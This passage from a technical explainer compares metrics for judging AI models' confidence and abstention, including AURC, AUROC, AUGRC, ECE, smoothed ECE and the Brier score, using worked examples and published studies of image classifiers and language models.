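*A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2024) derives the limit of these weights for a very large test set. The weight of an error is −ln *p*, where *p* is the share of all answers that rank at least as high as that error. The weight is 4.6 for an error 1% of the way down the list, 0.69 for one in the middle and 0.11 for one 90% of the way down. The weights average 1, so AURC is the error rate with the errors reweighted by rank. If a score carries no information, the errors fall evenly across the ranks and AURC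 equals the error rate.

They also show that estimates of AURC from a limited test set are generally biased, but the bias disappears as the set grows. Two reasonable formulas for the weights can give different results on a small set. The sum above gives 0.189 for the ten answers, while an alternative that replaces *p* with its expected value gives 0.176. An evaluator should therefore use the same formula and test questions for every model in a comparison.

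Even a perfect ranking leaves some area under the curve, because a system that answers everything has to accept its errors eventually. For an error rate of *r*, Geifman and colleagues add up the perfect ranker's selective risk over all coverages and get

best possible AURC ≈ *r* + (1 − *r*) ln(1 − *r*).

For their CIFAR-100 network, the formula gives 0.04800 and the exact sum is 0.04802. The approximation is poor with only ten answers. If four of them are wrong and ranked last, the formula gives 0.094, but the exact AURC is 0.113.

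Excess AURC is the model's AURC minus this best possible value. For the ten answers, it is 0.076. Rabanser and Papernot note that excess AURC equals their selective-classification gap averaged over all coverages. Geifman and colleagues introduced it to allow comparisons across problems of different difficulty, but it still depends on accuracy. Galil and colleagues compare two models, one 20% accurate and the other 80%, that each give all their answers the same confidence. Neither model can rank its answers at all, but their excess AURCs are about 0.32 and 0.18, respectively.

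*How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* corrects for this by dividing the excess by that of an uninformative score at the same accuracy. At any accuracy, the result is 0 for a perfect ranking and 1 for an uninformative one. For the ten answers, it is 0.26.

### AUROC

AUROC compares every right answer with every wrong one:

AUROC = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher + half the tied pairs) / all pairs.

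The six right and four wrong answers form 24 pairs. Wrong answer D ranks above right answers E, F and H, and wrong answer G ranks above H, so the other 20 pairs are in the right order and AUROC is 20/24, or 0.83. AUROC doesn't depend directly on the number of errors, so a model that is right 99% of the time and one that is right 30% of the time can both have an AUROC of 0.83. The estimate for the first model will be noisy unless the test set is large, because that model makes so few errors.

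Galil and colleagues found AUROCs between 0.77 and 0.88, with a median of 0.85, across 523 ImageNet classifiers. In psychological studies, people who rate their confidence in their own answers usually reach 0.6 to 0.75, though on different tasks.

AUROC requires each answer to be either right or wrong, but an outline of an organ can be mostly right. Ding and colleagues see an advantage in AURC because it can average any measure of error, such as the share of the outline that does not overlap with the correct one.

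### The generalized risk–coverage curve

AURC weights confident errors heavily, so it can rank two models differently from AUROC even when they are equally accurate. Suppose two models each answer ten questions and get two wrong. With answers ranked from most to least confident, the first model's errors are at ranks 1 and 10, and the second model's are at ranks 5 and 6. Both models have an AUROC of 0.5, but the first has an AURC of 0.303 and the second 0.149.

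Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, regard this as a defect. They think selective risk is the right number to give a patient whose scan the system has just processed, but that it shouldn't be averaged over thresholds because it ignores the inputs that the system declined. They instead average the generalized risk, which is the chance that the system accepts an input and answers it wrongly. The generalized risk, shown in the last column of the table above, can never fall as coverage rises.

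The area under the generalized risk–coverage curve, AUGRC, depends only on AUROC and the accuracy *a*:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × *a*(1 − *a*) + ½(1 − *a*)².

For the ten answers, AUGRC is 0.167 × 0.24 + 0.08 = 0.12, and lower is better. The first term measures ranking errors and is zero when AUROC is 1. The second is the area that remains even with a perfect ranking. AUGRC is also half the probability that two randomly drawn answers are either both wrong, or one right and one wrong with the wrong one ranked higher.

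In AUGRC, the weight of an error falls linearly from the top of the list to the bottom. In a test with 10,000 answers, an error at the top counts twice as much as an average error in AUGRC and 9.8 times as much in AURC. The two invented models, one with errors at ranks 1 and 10 and the other with errors at ranks 5 and 6, both have an AUGRC of 0.10.

Traub and colleagues compared two confidence methods for classifying CIFAR-10 images and found that AURC's weighting of errors decided which one scored better. One method had higher accuracy and higher AUROC but a worse AURC, because a handful of its 446 errors had very high confidence. The most confident errors of both methods were on images that were ambiguous or incorrectly labeled, so AURC may partly measure mistakes in the test set. In a larger comparison of 13 confidence methods on six datasets, replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top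 three methods on five of the datasets.

Those rank changes show that the choice of metric matters, but not that AUGRC is better for every user. A user who wants 40% coverage should choose the invented model with errors at ranks 5 and 6, because it makes no mistakes at that coverage, while the other model has a selective risk of 25%. A user who wants 70% coverage should choose the other model, which makes one error in seven answers instead of two. AURC gives more weight to low coverage, while AUGRC scores the two models equally even though each user should prefer a different one.

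### Comparing models of different accuracy

When two models are equally accurate, AUROC and the risk–coverage curve largely agree. Ding and colleagues proved that if one model's ROC curve is at least as good as the other's everywhere, so is its risk–coverage curve, and vice versa. This is because both models have the same number of right and wrong answers, so the one that accepts fewer wrong answers at a given coverage must accept more right ones. The areas under the two kinds of curve can still rank the models differently when the models' curves cross, as they do for the two invented models.

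Models of different sizes are rarely equally accurate, and researchers disagree about how to compare them. To make their case, Ding and colleagues trained a 100-layer DenseNet, a type of image classifier, and tested it on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. They then counted its least confident correct answers as wrong, without changing any confidence score. An altered version can never have a lower selective risk than the original at the same coverage, so a good metric should not give it a better score.

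| Right answers changed to wrong | Accuracy | AUROC | AUPR | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.30% | 93.71% | 43.36% | 0.438% |
| 20 | 95.10% | 94.17% | 52.36% | 0.439% |
| 100 | 94.30% | 95.80% | 72.80% | 0.456% |
| 300 | 92.30% | 98.08% | 91.64% | 0.605% |

AUROC rose as the network got worse, and so did AUPR, the area under the precision–recall curve, which measures how well low confidence picks out the mistakes. Of the three metrics, only AURC got worse with each change, so Ding and colleagues concluded that it is the only reliable one when the models differ. They also rejected excess AURC. The formula for the best possible area confirms their objection, since the excess falls from about 0.33% for the original network to 0.30% for the version with 300 changes. AUGRC, which Traub and colleagues proposed later, gets worse as the network does, rising from about 0.39% to 0.43%.

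The ten answers show why AUROC improves. H is the right answer with the lowest confidence, and it ranks below two errors, D and G. If H were wrong, those two misordered pairs would disappear, and H would form five new, correctly ordered pairs with the remaining right answers, which all rank above it. AUROC would rise from 0.83 to 0.92, while accuracy would fall from 60% to 50% and AURC would worsen from 0.189 to 0.222.

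Galil and colleagues raise several objections. They doubt that a real model could change its answer while keeping exactly the same confidence. Among their 523 classifiers, the rank correlation between AUROC and accuracy was only 0.03, so AUROC did not generally favor inaccurate models. They also argue that the altered network's confidence does distinguish its correct answers from its mistakes better than before. If someone kept changing answers until AUROC reached 1, users could tell from the model's confidence exactly when to trust it.

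The first objection doesn't affect the argument, because the experiment tests the metric, and a metric that improves when a system gets strictly worse cannot be used alone to choose a system. The last objection is correct about the altered model but doesn't make that model worth using. Once E, F and H are wrong, only A, B and C are right, and a threshold of 0.90 separates them perfectly from the rest. The original model accepts the same three right answers at that threshold, and its user can also get more right answers by accepting a few errors.

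The earlier example of the two stock-market models is a stronger argument for AUROC. Model A is 95% accurate but equally confident in every answer, while model B is 40% accurate but ranks its answers perfectly. Model B's confidence scores can therefore be used to select a set of answers without errors, which isn't possible with model A's. The altered DenseNet had no such advantage over the model it was compared with.

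| Metric | Model A | Model B | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk at 40% coverage | 5% | 0% | How often are the accepted answers wrong at this workload? |
| Coverage at 99% accuracy | 0% | 40% | How much can the system answer while meeting this standard? |
| AURC | 0.05 | 0.23 | What is the average selective risk if every coverage matters equally? |
| Excess AURC | 0.05 | 0 | How much of that average would a perfect ranking remove? |
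| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 | How well does confidence separate the model's own right and wrong answers? |
| AUGRC | 0.025 | 0.18 | Averaged over coverages, how often does an input end in an accepted error? |

Model A gives every answer the same confidence, so accepting fewer answers leaves its risk at 5% and its AURC at 0.05. Model B ranks its answers perfectly, so its AURC is the lowest possible for an error rate of 60%, which is 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4, or 0.23. (Galil and colleagues print 0.12, which does not match the formula.) Model A also has the lower ECE, at 0 against 0.40 for model B.

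Model A scores better on AURC and AUGRC, and model B scores better on AUROC and excess AURC, but the two curves are more useful for choosing between them. Model B makes no errors up to 40% coverage, but every further answer it accepts is wrong. Its risk passes model A's 5% at about 42% coverage and reaches one third at 60% coverage. The choice therefore depends on how many stocks the investor has to trade, which a single score for each model can't show.

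### When real curves cross

Galil and colleagues found the same conflict between two real ImageNet classifiers: EfficientNet-V2-XL, a large convolutional network, and ViT-B/32-SAM, a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. EfficientNet-V2-XL has higher accuracy over the full test set and a better AURC. But it makes so many mistakes among its most confident answers that its selective accuracy doesn't exceed 95% at any coverage. ViT-B/32-SAM stays above 95% at every coverage below 50%.

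A user who needed more than 95% accuracy could not use EfficientNet-V2-XL at all, whatever its AURC. This is also a partial counterexample to the complaint that AURC puts too much weight on confident errors. The network's confident errors made it unusable for a demanding task, but it still had the better AURC because its risk was lower at high coverage.

Ding and colleagues are right that AUROC cannot show which of two models with different accuracy makes the better abstaining system. Galil and colleagues are also right that an improvement in AURC is not evidence of better ranking, because it may come entirely from accuracy. Someone who replaces a small model with a larger one usually needs to know both whether the system improved and why. The two models' curves show whether it improved at each coverage, and accuracy and AUROC, reported separately, help explain why. When there are too many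 models to compare curve by curve, AUGRC is a reasonable summary because it improves whenever accuracy or AUROC improves and the other stays the same.

### Models trained to abstain by themselves

All these metrics assume that the model gives every question an answer and a score. Some developers instead train a language model to decide when to write "I don't know". Such a model has no threshold to vary, so its coverage and its error rate on the questions it answers give a single point on the risk–coverage plot, rather than the curve needed to compute AURC.

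Studies of such models often report a single score, and Zhang and colleagues explain why this can mislead. Suppose one model answers 5% of the questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first looks better when scored by the share of all questions answered wrongly (0.05% against 8%), but the second looks better when scored by the share answered correctly (4.95% against 72%). Neither score shows which model is better at abstaining, because the second might also be 99% accurate on the 5% of questions it is most confident about. A model could even reduce its share of wrong answers by declining questions at random.

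Zhang and colleagues therefore compare the two kinds of system at matched coverage. They count the questions the trained model answered, *k*, and measure its error rate on them. They then take a model that answers everything, sort its answers by confidence and keep the top *k*, choosing at random among ties at the cutoff. The system with the lower error rate on its *k* answers is better at that coverage. The comparison uses only the questions on which every system produced a valid output.

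They applied this to TruthRL, a training method that rewards a model with 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, with an adjustable reward for abstaining. With that reward set to 0, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained this way answered 72.7% of the questions in TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and 16.2% of its answers were wrong. Before this training, with the entropy of ten sampled answers as the confidence score, 22.1% of the model's answers were wrong when it answered the same share of questions.

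The difference could come from better answers or from better choices about what to decline. Zhang and colleagues separate the two with an exact formula for the risk at coverage *c*:

risk = *r*₀/*c* − *G*₁ − *G*₂ × (1 − *c*)/*c*

Here *r*₀ is the error rate of the starting model when it answers everything. *G*₁ is the number of wrong answers that training corrected, minus the number of right answers that it spoiled, divided by the number of questions answered. *G*₂ is the share of the declined questions that the starting model would have got wrong. In percentage points, the results for TriviaQA are:

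| System | *r*₀/*c* | Better answers | Declined errors | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthRL | 54.7 | −6.1 | −32.4 | 16.2 |
| Starting model with a threshold | 54.7 | 0 | −32.6 | 22.1 |

The trained model was slightly worse at choosing which questions to decline, and its whole advantage came from better answers. The pattern was similar on average across three models and three sets of questions. The starting model would have got about 84% of the declined questions wrong, whether the trained model or the threshold chose them.

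This result depends on the confidence score. When Zhang and colleagues ranked the starting model's TriviaQA answers by average token log-probability instead, only 44% of the declined answers were wrong. The formula then gives a risk of 38.3%, only slightly below the 39.8% error rate of the model that answers everything. Comparing TruthRL with that weak score would have made it look far better at abstaining.

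The comparison also depends on how the other model was trained. Zhang and colleagues trained the starting model only to answer correctly, then applied a threshold to the entropy score. This reduced its risk on TriviaQA from 22.1% to 17.7% at the same coverage, closing most of the gap to TruthRL. When they instead scored answers with a linear classifier that predicts mistakes from the model's internal state, the accuracy-trained models had a lower risk than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, and their average risk was 1.5 points lower. That margin is small given that another language model graded the answers. The grader agreed with human judges on 91% of a sample of 300 outputs, and nearly all its mistakes were rejections of correct answers.

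Varying the reward for abstaining gave Zhang and colleagues little control over a trained abstainer's coverage, which makes it hard to trace a curve this way. When they raised the reward from −1 to −0.9, coverage dropped abruptly, and further increases changed it only a little or in no consistent direction. In eight of the nine combinations of model and question set, three versions trained with different rewards had coverages within five percentage points of each other.

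Adding a confidence threshold to a model trained to abstain can only lower its coverage, because the threshold can remove answers the model gave but cannot supply answers to questions it declined. The curve of error rate against coverage therefore ends at the model's own coverage. An evaluator can still compare two such models of different sizes by applying a threshold to the one that answers more questions until its coverage matches the other's, then comparing their error rates.

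## Measuring calibration

A single answer is either right or wrong, so measuring calibration requires grouping answers of similar confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The result depends on how the answers are grouped, so two evaluators can report quite different calibration errors for the same answers and confidence scores.

### Reliability diagrams, ECE and maximum error

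To draw a reliability diagram, the evaluator divides the confidence scale from 0 to 1 into intervals called bins and sorts the answers into them. The diagram plots the accuracy of each bin against its average confidence. Points on the diagonal show perfect calibration, and points below it show overconfidence. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, advises against placing each point at the centre of its bin, because the answers may cluster near one end. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* notes that the diagram does not show how many answers each bin holds, so it is best read next to a histogram of the confidence scores.

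With three bins, the ten answers used earlier give:

| Confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 or more | A, B, C | 0.953 | 1.000 | −0.047 |
| 0.70 to 0.89 | D, E, F | 0.813 | 0.667 | +0.147 |
| Below 0.70 | G, H, I, J | 0.575 | 0.250 | +0.325 |

ECE averages the sizes of these gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers. If bin *k* holds *n*ₖ of the *n* answers,

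ECE = Σ (*n*ₖ/*n*) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|.

For the ten answers, this is 0.3 × 0.047 + 0.3 × 0.147 + 0.4 × 0.325, or 0.188. Maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest gap in any bin, here 0.325.

Both metrics measure only the calibration of the model's confidence in its chosen answer. Lane distinguishes this from class-wise calibration, which covers the probabilities of all the classes. The self-driving car needs class-wise calibration if its detector can label a shape as a shadow and still pass on a 2% probability that it is a pedestrian.

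### How the choice of bins changes the result

Evaluators usually give all bins the same width or put the same number of answers in each. The table shows the ten answers binned in several ways, with a score on a boundary going into the lower bin.

| Bins | ECE | MCE |
|---|---|---|
| One bin for everything | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| Two bins of five answers | 0.160 | 0.200 |
| Ten bins of equal width | 0.188 | 0.500 |
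| Five bins of two answers | 0.260 | 0.525 |
| Ten bins of one answer | 0.356 | 0.880 |

Splitting a bin can raise expected calibration error (ECE) but never lower it, so ECE is lowest with a single bin, where it equals the difference between average confidence and overall accuracy, here 0.16. With one answer per bin, each bin's accuracy is 0 or 1, and ECE mostly reflects the gap between fractional confidences and answers that are either right or wrong.

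Even the choice of bin for boundary scores can change the ECE. If scores of exactly 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70 go into the upper bin instead, the ECE with ten equal-width bins rises from 0.188 to 0.248. Verbalized confidence is especially sensitive to this choice. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models tend to round their stated confidence to the nearest 5%, which puts many scores exactly on a boundary.

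The number of bins can also change comparisons in practice. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three confidence scores on the same 842 questions. With ten bins of equal width, stated confidence and a probe of the model's internal state were almost tied, with ECEs of 0.033 and 0.034. With fifteen bins, the ECEs were 0.037 and 0.050. An ECE is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the bins, and comparisons between models should use the same bins.

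### Errors that cancel inside a bin

Ding and colleagues found a large calibration error that ten equal-width confidence bins did not reveal. For their 100-layer DenseNet on CIFAR-10, average confidence and accuracy in the bin from 0.9 to 1.0 differed by only 2.15 percentage points. But answers with confidence between 0.90 and 0.91 were right only half the time, and accuracy between 0.90 and 0.96 was below 73%. Most of the network's answers had confidence above 0.98, where the error was small, so they dominated the bin's average.

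A threshold of 0.90 would admit the unreliable answers between 0.90 and 0.96, and software that treated 0.90 as a probability would predict one error in ten when the actual rate was one in two. These answers were also too common to dismiss, since there were more of them per unit of confidence than in the nine lower bins.

Calibration errors in opposite directions can cancel completely within a bin. Suppose a bin contains 50 answers with confidence 0.92, all correct, and 50 with confidence 0.98, of which 45 are correct. Average confidence and accuracy are both 0.95, so the bin adds nothing to ECE, although every score in it is off by 0.08. Ding and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, binned ECE equals the true calibration error only if the errors within each bin all have the same direction, and is otherwise too low.

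Narrower bins cannot separate calibration errors that cancel at the same score. For example, the recalibrated model gives every answer 0.8, although all its mistakes come from confusing minutes with hours. Lane describes a grouping diagram that can reveal such errors by splitting the answers in each bin into two groups whose accuracy differs as much as possible. This method requires information about the inputs as well as the scores.

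### Small bins and small test sets

Narrow bins reduce cancellation but contain fewer answers. If the true accuracy in a bin is 90%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is about 9.5 percentage points with ten answers and 0.95 with a thousand. This noise doesn't average out across bins, because ECE counts every deviation as positive.

Even a perfectly calibrated model usually has an ECE above zero. If all its scores are close to 0.9 and the evaluator uses fifteen bins with equal numbers of answers, chance alone gives an average ECE of about 0.05 with 300 answers and 0.005 with 30,000.

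Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured the bias in calibration error estimates by simulating models whose true calibration error they knew, with scores fitted to those of real image classifiers. The upward bias was greatest for perfectly calibrated models, and bins of equal count consistently gave less bias than bins of equal width. When most scores are near 1, the lower equal-width bins contain few answers, so accuracy in those bins is hard to estimate.

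In a further simulation, detecting a calibration error of 2% took more than 10,000 answers. Fewer than 500 answers were enough to reliably detect only errors above 10%. The simulation used the root of the mean squared gap between confidence and accuracy, which gives large gaps more weight than ordinary ECE does. So on a test of 500 questions, a difference of one or two points in ECE between a small and a large model is weak evidence that either is better calibrated.

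The evaluator can estimate how much the metric varies by bootstrapping, which means resampling the test set with replacement many times and recomputing the metric each time. Bootstrapping does not remove the upward bias, but Roelofs and colleagues recommend two estimators that reduce it. The first estimates the bias in each bin and subtracts it. The second, which is their own, uses equal-count bins and increases their number until any further increase would make accuracy fall from one bin to the next as confidence rises. The first did better on perfectly calibrated models, and the second did better on models fitted to real classifiers.

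In one study of ten image classifiers, the choice of estimator affected which of three recalibration methods was selected. Standard ECE selected the same method as a reference based on fitted calibration curves for three of the classifiers, and the study's own estimator did so for seven.

The best number of bins depends on the size of the test set. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) derived an upper bound on the total bias that is lowest when the number of bins grows as the cube root of the number of answers. With eight times as many answers, the number of bins doubles and the bound falls by half, a slow improvement that is inherent to binning.

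### Adaptive bins

Both equal width and equal count can give a poor picture when most scores are close to 1. Ding and colleagues found that, with 50 or 100 bins of equal count, one very wide bin covered the low scores while far too many bins divided up the high ones. Their adaptive bins instead tie the number of answers in a bin to its width:

*n* = 0.25 × (*Z*/*ε*)².

This is the usual sample size for estimating a proportion with a margin of error *ε*. *Z* depends on the level of confidence required in the estimate, and 0.25 is the largest possible variance of a right-or-wrong outcome. They set *ε* equal to the width of the bin and used an 80% level, for which *Z* is about 1.28. A bin 0.1 wide then needs about 41 answers, and a bin 0.02 wide needs about 1,000. Bins are therefore narrow where answers are plentiful and wide where they are scarce. (Some other papers, such as *Estimating Expected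 Calibration Errors* (2021), use "adaptive" to mean equal-count bins.)

Adaptive binning produced an average of 12.6 bins for the networks tested on CIFAR-10 and 21.2 on CIFAR-100, where the scores were more spread out. The adaptive ECE was only slightly higher than the ordinary ECE. Adaptive binning helped more with reliability diagrams and MCE. Without it, a few answers in one sparse bin can determine the MCE.

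*Socrates Loss* (2026), which proposes a training method for calibration, leaves out MCE for this reason. But MCE is meant to find large errors that an average hides. In a test of filling gaps in proofs, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had an error of only 0.008 in its most confident bin but an MCE of 0.5. An error that large is serious if the bin holds a tenth of the answers, but it may be chance if the bin holds only two answers. Reports of MCE should therefore include the number of answers in the bin that produced it.

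### Smoothed ECE

Binned ECE can also jump when the scores hardly change. A model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.5 and is right half the time has an ECE of zero. Raising the right answers to 0.501 and lowering the wrong ones to 0.499 puts them on opposite sides of a bin boundary at 0.5. One bin is now 100% accurate and the other 0%, so ECE rises to 0.499.

Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, show the same problem with a wider range of scores. They raised the scores of right answers and lowered those of wrong answers, by at most 0.05 each. With twenty bins, ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.31, while their smoothed version stayed nearly constant.

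Smoothed ECE replaces the bins with a bell-shaped weighting curve. At each point *t* on the confidence scale, it adds up the differences between outcome and confidence, giving more weight to answers whose confidence is close to *t*. It then takes the absolute value and integrates over the whole scale:

smoothed ECE = ∫ |(1/*n*) Σ *K*(*t*, *c*ᵢ) × (*y*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ)| d*t*.

Here *c*ᵢ is the confidence of answer *i*, *y*ᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *K* is the weighting curve, reflected at 0 and 1 so that no weight falls outside the scale. Widening the curve never raises the result. Błasiok and Nakkiran use the one width that equals the resulting error, so an error of 0.05 comes from a curve of width 0.05. The evaluator therefore doesn't have to choose bins or a width.

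Smoothed ECE is always between ½*d* and 2√*d*, where *d* is the average distance the scores would have to move to become perfectly calibrated. These bounds prevent jumps like the one above, but the range is wide, since a distance of 0.01 allows any value from 0.005 to 0.2.

Smoothing is less useful when a model uses only a few confidence values, as with verbalized confidence. Błasiok and Nakkiran suggest treating each value as its own bin in such cases. Even with smoothing, regions with many predictions can still dominate the average, so a model could have a low smoothed ECE despite a large error in a sparse region, such as the one Ding and colleagues found.

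### Brier score and log loss

Two other common metrics, the Brier score and log loss, don't use bins, and lower is better for both. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, which Dey and colleagues split into three terms. For the ten answers it is 0.203. Log loss is the average over all answers of −ln *c* for right answers and −ln(1 − *c*) for wrong ones, where *c* is the confidence. For the same ten answers it is 0.582. (Cross-entropy instead uses the probability of the correct label, even when the model chose another.)

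A model gets the best expected Brier score by stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is *p* and the model states *q*, the expected squared error is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²,

which is lowest when *q* equals *p*. Metrics with this property, which log loss shares, are called strictly proper scoring rules. ECE is not one of them, because a model can reach zero by giving every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy.

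Log loss penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than squared error does. Raising the confidence of D, which is wrong, from 0.88 to 0.999 increases its squared error from 0.77 to 1.00 but its log loss from 2.1 to 6.9. A single wrong answer with a stated confidence of 100% makes the average log loss infinite. Evaluators who use log loss for verbalized confidence have to cap the scores, and the cap affects the result.

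As *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) explains, Murphy showed in 1973 that the Brier score has three parts:

Brier = calibration − resolution + base rate.

The calibration term is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better. Resolution is the average squared difference between the accuracy at each confidence level and the overall accuracy *a*. It is high when the model's confidence separates likely right answers from likely wrong ones. The base-rate term is *a*(1 − *a*), which is the Brier score of a model that gives every answer a confidence of *a*.

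In the three-bin example, if each of the ten answers had the average confidence of its bin, the three terms would be 0.049, 0.098 and 0.240, and the Brier score would be 0.191. The actual Brier score is 0.203 because confidence varies within the bins. This is below the base-rate term of 0.240, so the confidence scores are more useful than a constant 0.6 would be.

A Brier score can improve because of better resolution or a different base rate even as calibration gets worse. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, for example, 28% of the answers to 842 questions were right, so the base-rate term was 0.202 for all three confidence scores.

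| Confidence score | ECE (ten bins) | Calibration term | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, recalibrated | 0.033 | 0.0017 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe of the internal state | 0.034 | 0.0022 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement between ten samples | 0.068 | 0.0081 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Agreement had the best Brier score despite having the worst calibration, because its resolution was twice that of stated confidence. Stated confidence had a low ECE because it stayed near the overall accuracy, and in nine of the ten test conditions it never exceeded 0.50.

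When models differ in accuracy, the base-rate term changes too. The perfectly calibrated model that always gives 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.25. A model that is right 90% of the time and always gives 1.0 is worse calibrated, with an ECE of 0.10, but has a lower Brier score, also 0.10. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) gives the Brier score for a model with constant confidence *q* and accuracy *a* as *q*² + *a*(1 − 2*q*). When *q* is above 0.5, higher accuracy lowers the Brier score at the same confidence.

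Log loss also combines calibration with other quantities in a single number. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, showed that strictly proper scores in general split into terms for calibration, resolution and base rate. A comparison of model sizes should therefore report the terms separately.

### When most scores are near the top

Accurate image classifiers put most of their answers in the highest-confidence bin, and language models often state high confidence whether or not they are accurate. Stated confidence averaged 88% across the question sets in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*.

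If nearly all the answers are in one bin, ECE is close to the difference between average confidence and accuracy. The same is true with many bins if the model is overconfident in all of them, because gaps in the same direction don't cancel. This explains why adaptive bins barely changed the ECE that Ding and colleagues measured.

*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested language models on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions with ten options each. Gemma-3-4B answered 15.7% correctly, and its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.783. Across the main models tested, average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy. The ECE of 0.783 is about equal to the largest of these gaps, which can be calculated without bins.

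*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that uniformly high confidence can also produce a deceptively low ECE when accuracy is high, as it did for the stock-market model that was always 95% confident. If a larger model's accuracy rises from 70% to 90% while its confidence stays at 95%, its ECE falls from 0.25 to 0.05.

*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* reports expected calibration error (ECE) alongside the signed difference between average confidence and accuracy. The sign shows whether the model is overconfident or underconfident overall. If ECE equals the absolute value of this difference, dividing the answers into bins has added no information. In an example with ten answers in three bins, ECE is 0.188 and the difference is 0.16, so the model must be overconfident in some bins and underconfident in others.

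### Models that abstain

Declined questions usually have no confidence score, so evaluators often compute calibration only over the questions the model answered, as *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) does. The result then depends on how many questions the model answers. With the same three bins and the same confidence scores, the ECE in the ten-answer example is 0.188 at full coverage, 0.104 if the system accepts only A to H, and 0.047 if it accepts only A to C.

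Coverage differs greatly between models. In *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, Ravikumar (2026) cites results for eight language models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The share of questions they did not attempt ranged from 0.9% for GPT-4o-mini to 75.3% for Claude 3 Haiku. Ravikumar argues that calibration figures are strictly comparable only at the same coverage, because a model that answers only when confident may look better calibrated for that reason alone.

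An evaluator can use a threshold to match two models' coverage, as when comparing error rates, but the models may still have answered different questions, one set easier than the other. Where possible, it is better to collect an answer and a confidence score for every question, including those the system would decline. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, which compared several ways of scoring one model's answers. They computed AUROC and Brier scores on the same candidate answers for every method, before applying any threshold to choose which answers the user would see.

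## How to tell what changed when a model grew

A larger model can differ from a smaller one in three ways that affect these metrics. It may get more answers right, it may be more or less confident overall, and its confidence may separate right answers from wrong ones better or worse (discrimination). ECE depends on accuracy and the overall level of confidence, while AURC depends on accuracy and discrimination. AUROC comes closest to isolating discrimination, but it can change just because the model corrects some of its errors.

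### More right answers at the same confidence

Suppose three models of increasing size all give every answer a confidence of 0.9, and are right 60%, 85% and 98% of the time, respectively.

| Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AURC | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | +0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| 85% | +0.05 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| 98% | −0.08 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.5 |

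The confidence scores are identical in all three rows. ECE falls from 0.30 to 0.05 as accuracy rises towards 0.9, then grows to 0.08 because accuracy passes it. ECE alone might suggest that the middle model had learned to judge its answers and that the largest had become somewhat worse at it. AURC improves twentyfold, although the confidence scores don't help users pick out errors from any of the models. Only AUROC, which stays constant, shows that abstaining is as useless with the largest model as with the smallest.

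*When Calibration Rankings Reverse* gives a formula for this effect when confidence varies. Suppose a model's confidence averages *μ*₁ on its right answers and *μ*₀ on its wrong ones, and that these distributions stay the same as accuracy rises from *a* to *b*. If the model is overconfident in every bin throughout, then

fall in ECE = (*b* − *a*) × (1 − *μ*₁ + *μ*₀).

When confidence is constant, *μ*₁ equals *μ*₀, so each extra point of accuracy lowers ECE by one point, as in the first two rows. For a model whose average confidence is 0.9 when right and 0.7 when wrong, each extra point of accuracy would still lower ECE by 0.8 points.

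Real models can come close to the constant case. In Shen's tests of small language models, the median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every combination of model and test. ECE fell with size because accuracy rose toward that level.

### A larger model that ranks worse but abstains better

In the next example, all three properties change. Each model answers 100 questions and uses only two levels of confidence.

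| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| More confident answers | 50 at 0.80, of which 45 right | 90 at 0.99, of which 82 right |
| Less confident answers | 50 at 0.40, of which 20 right | 10 at 0.60, of which 4 right |
| Accuracy | 65% | 86% |
| Average confidence on right answers | 0.68 | 0.97 |
| Average confidence on wrong answers | 0.46 | 0.82 |
| AURC (ties in random order) | 0.18 | 0.09 |
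| ECE | 0.050 | 0.091 |
| AUROC | 0.775 | 0.691 |

The small model's ECE comes entirely from the more confident half of its answers, which are 90% accurate at a confidence of 0.80. Its ECE is therefore 0.5 × 0.10, or 0.05. The large model is overconfident at both confidence levels, by 0.079 on 90% of its answers and by 0.20 on the other 10%, so its ECE is 0.9 × 0.079 + 0.1 × 0.20, or 0.091.

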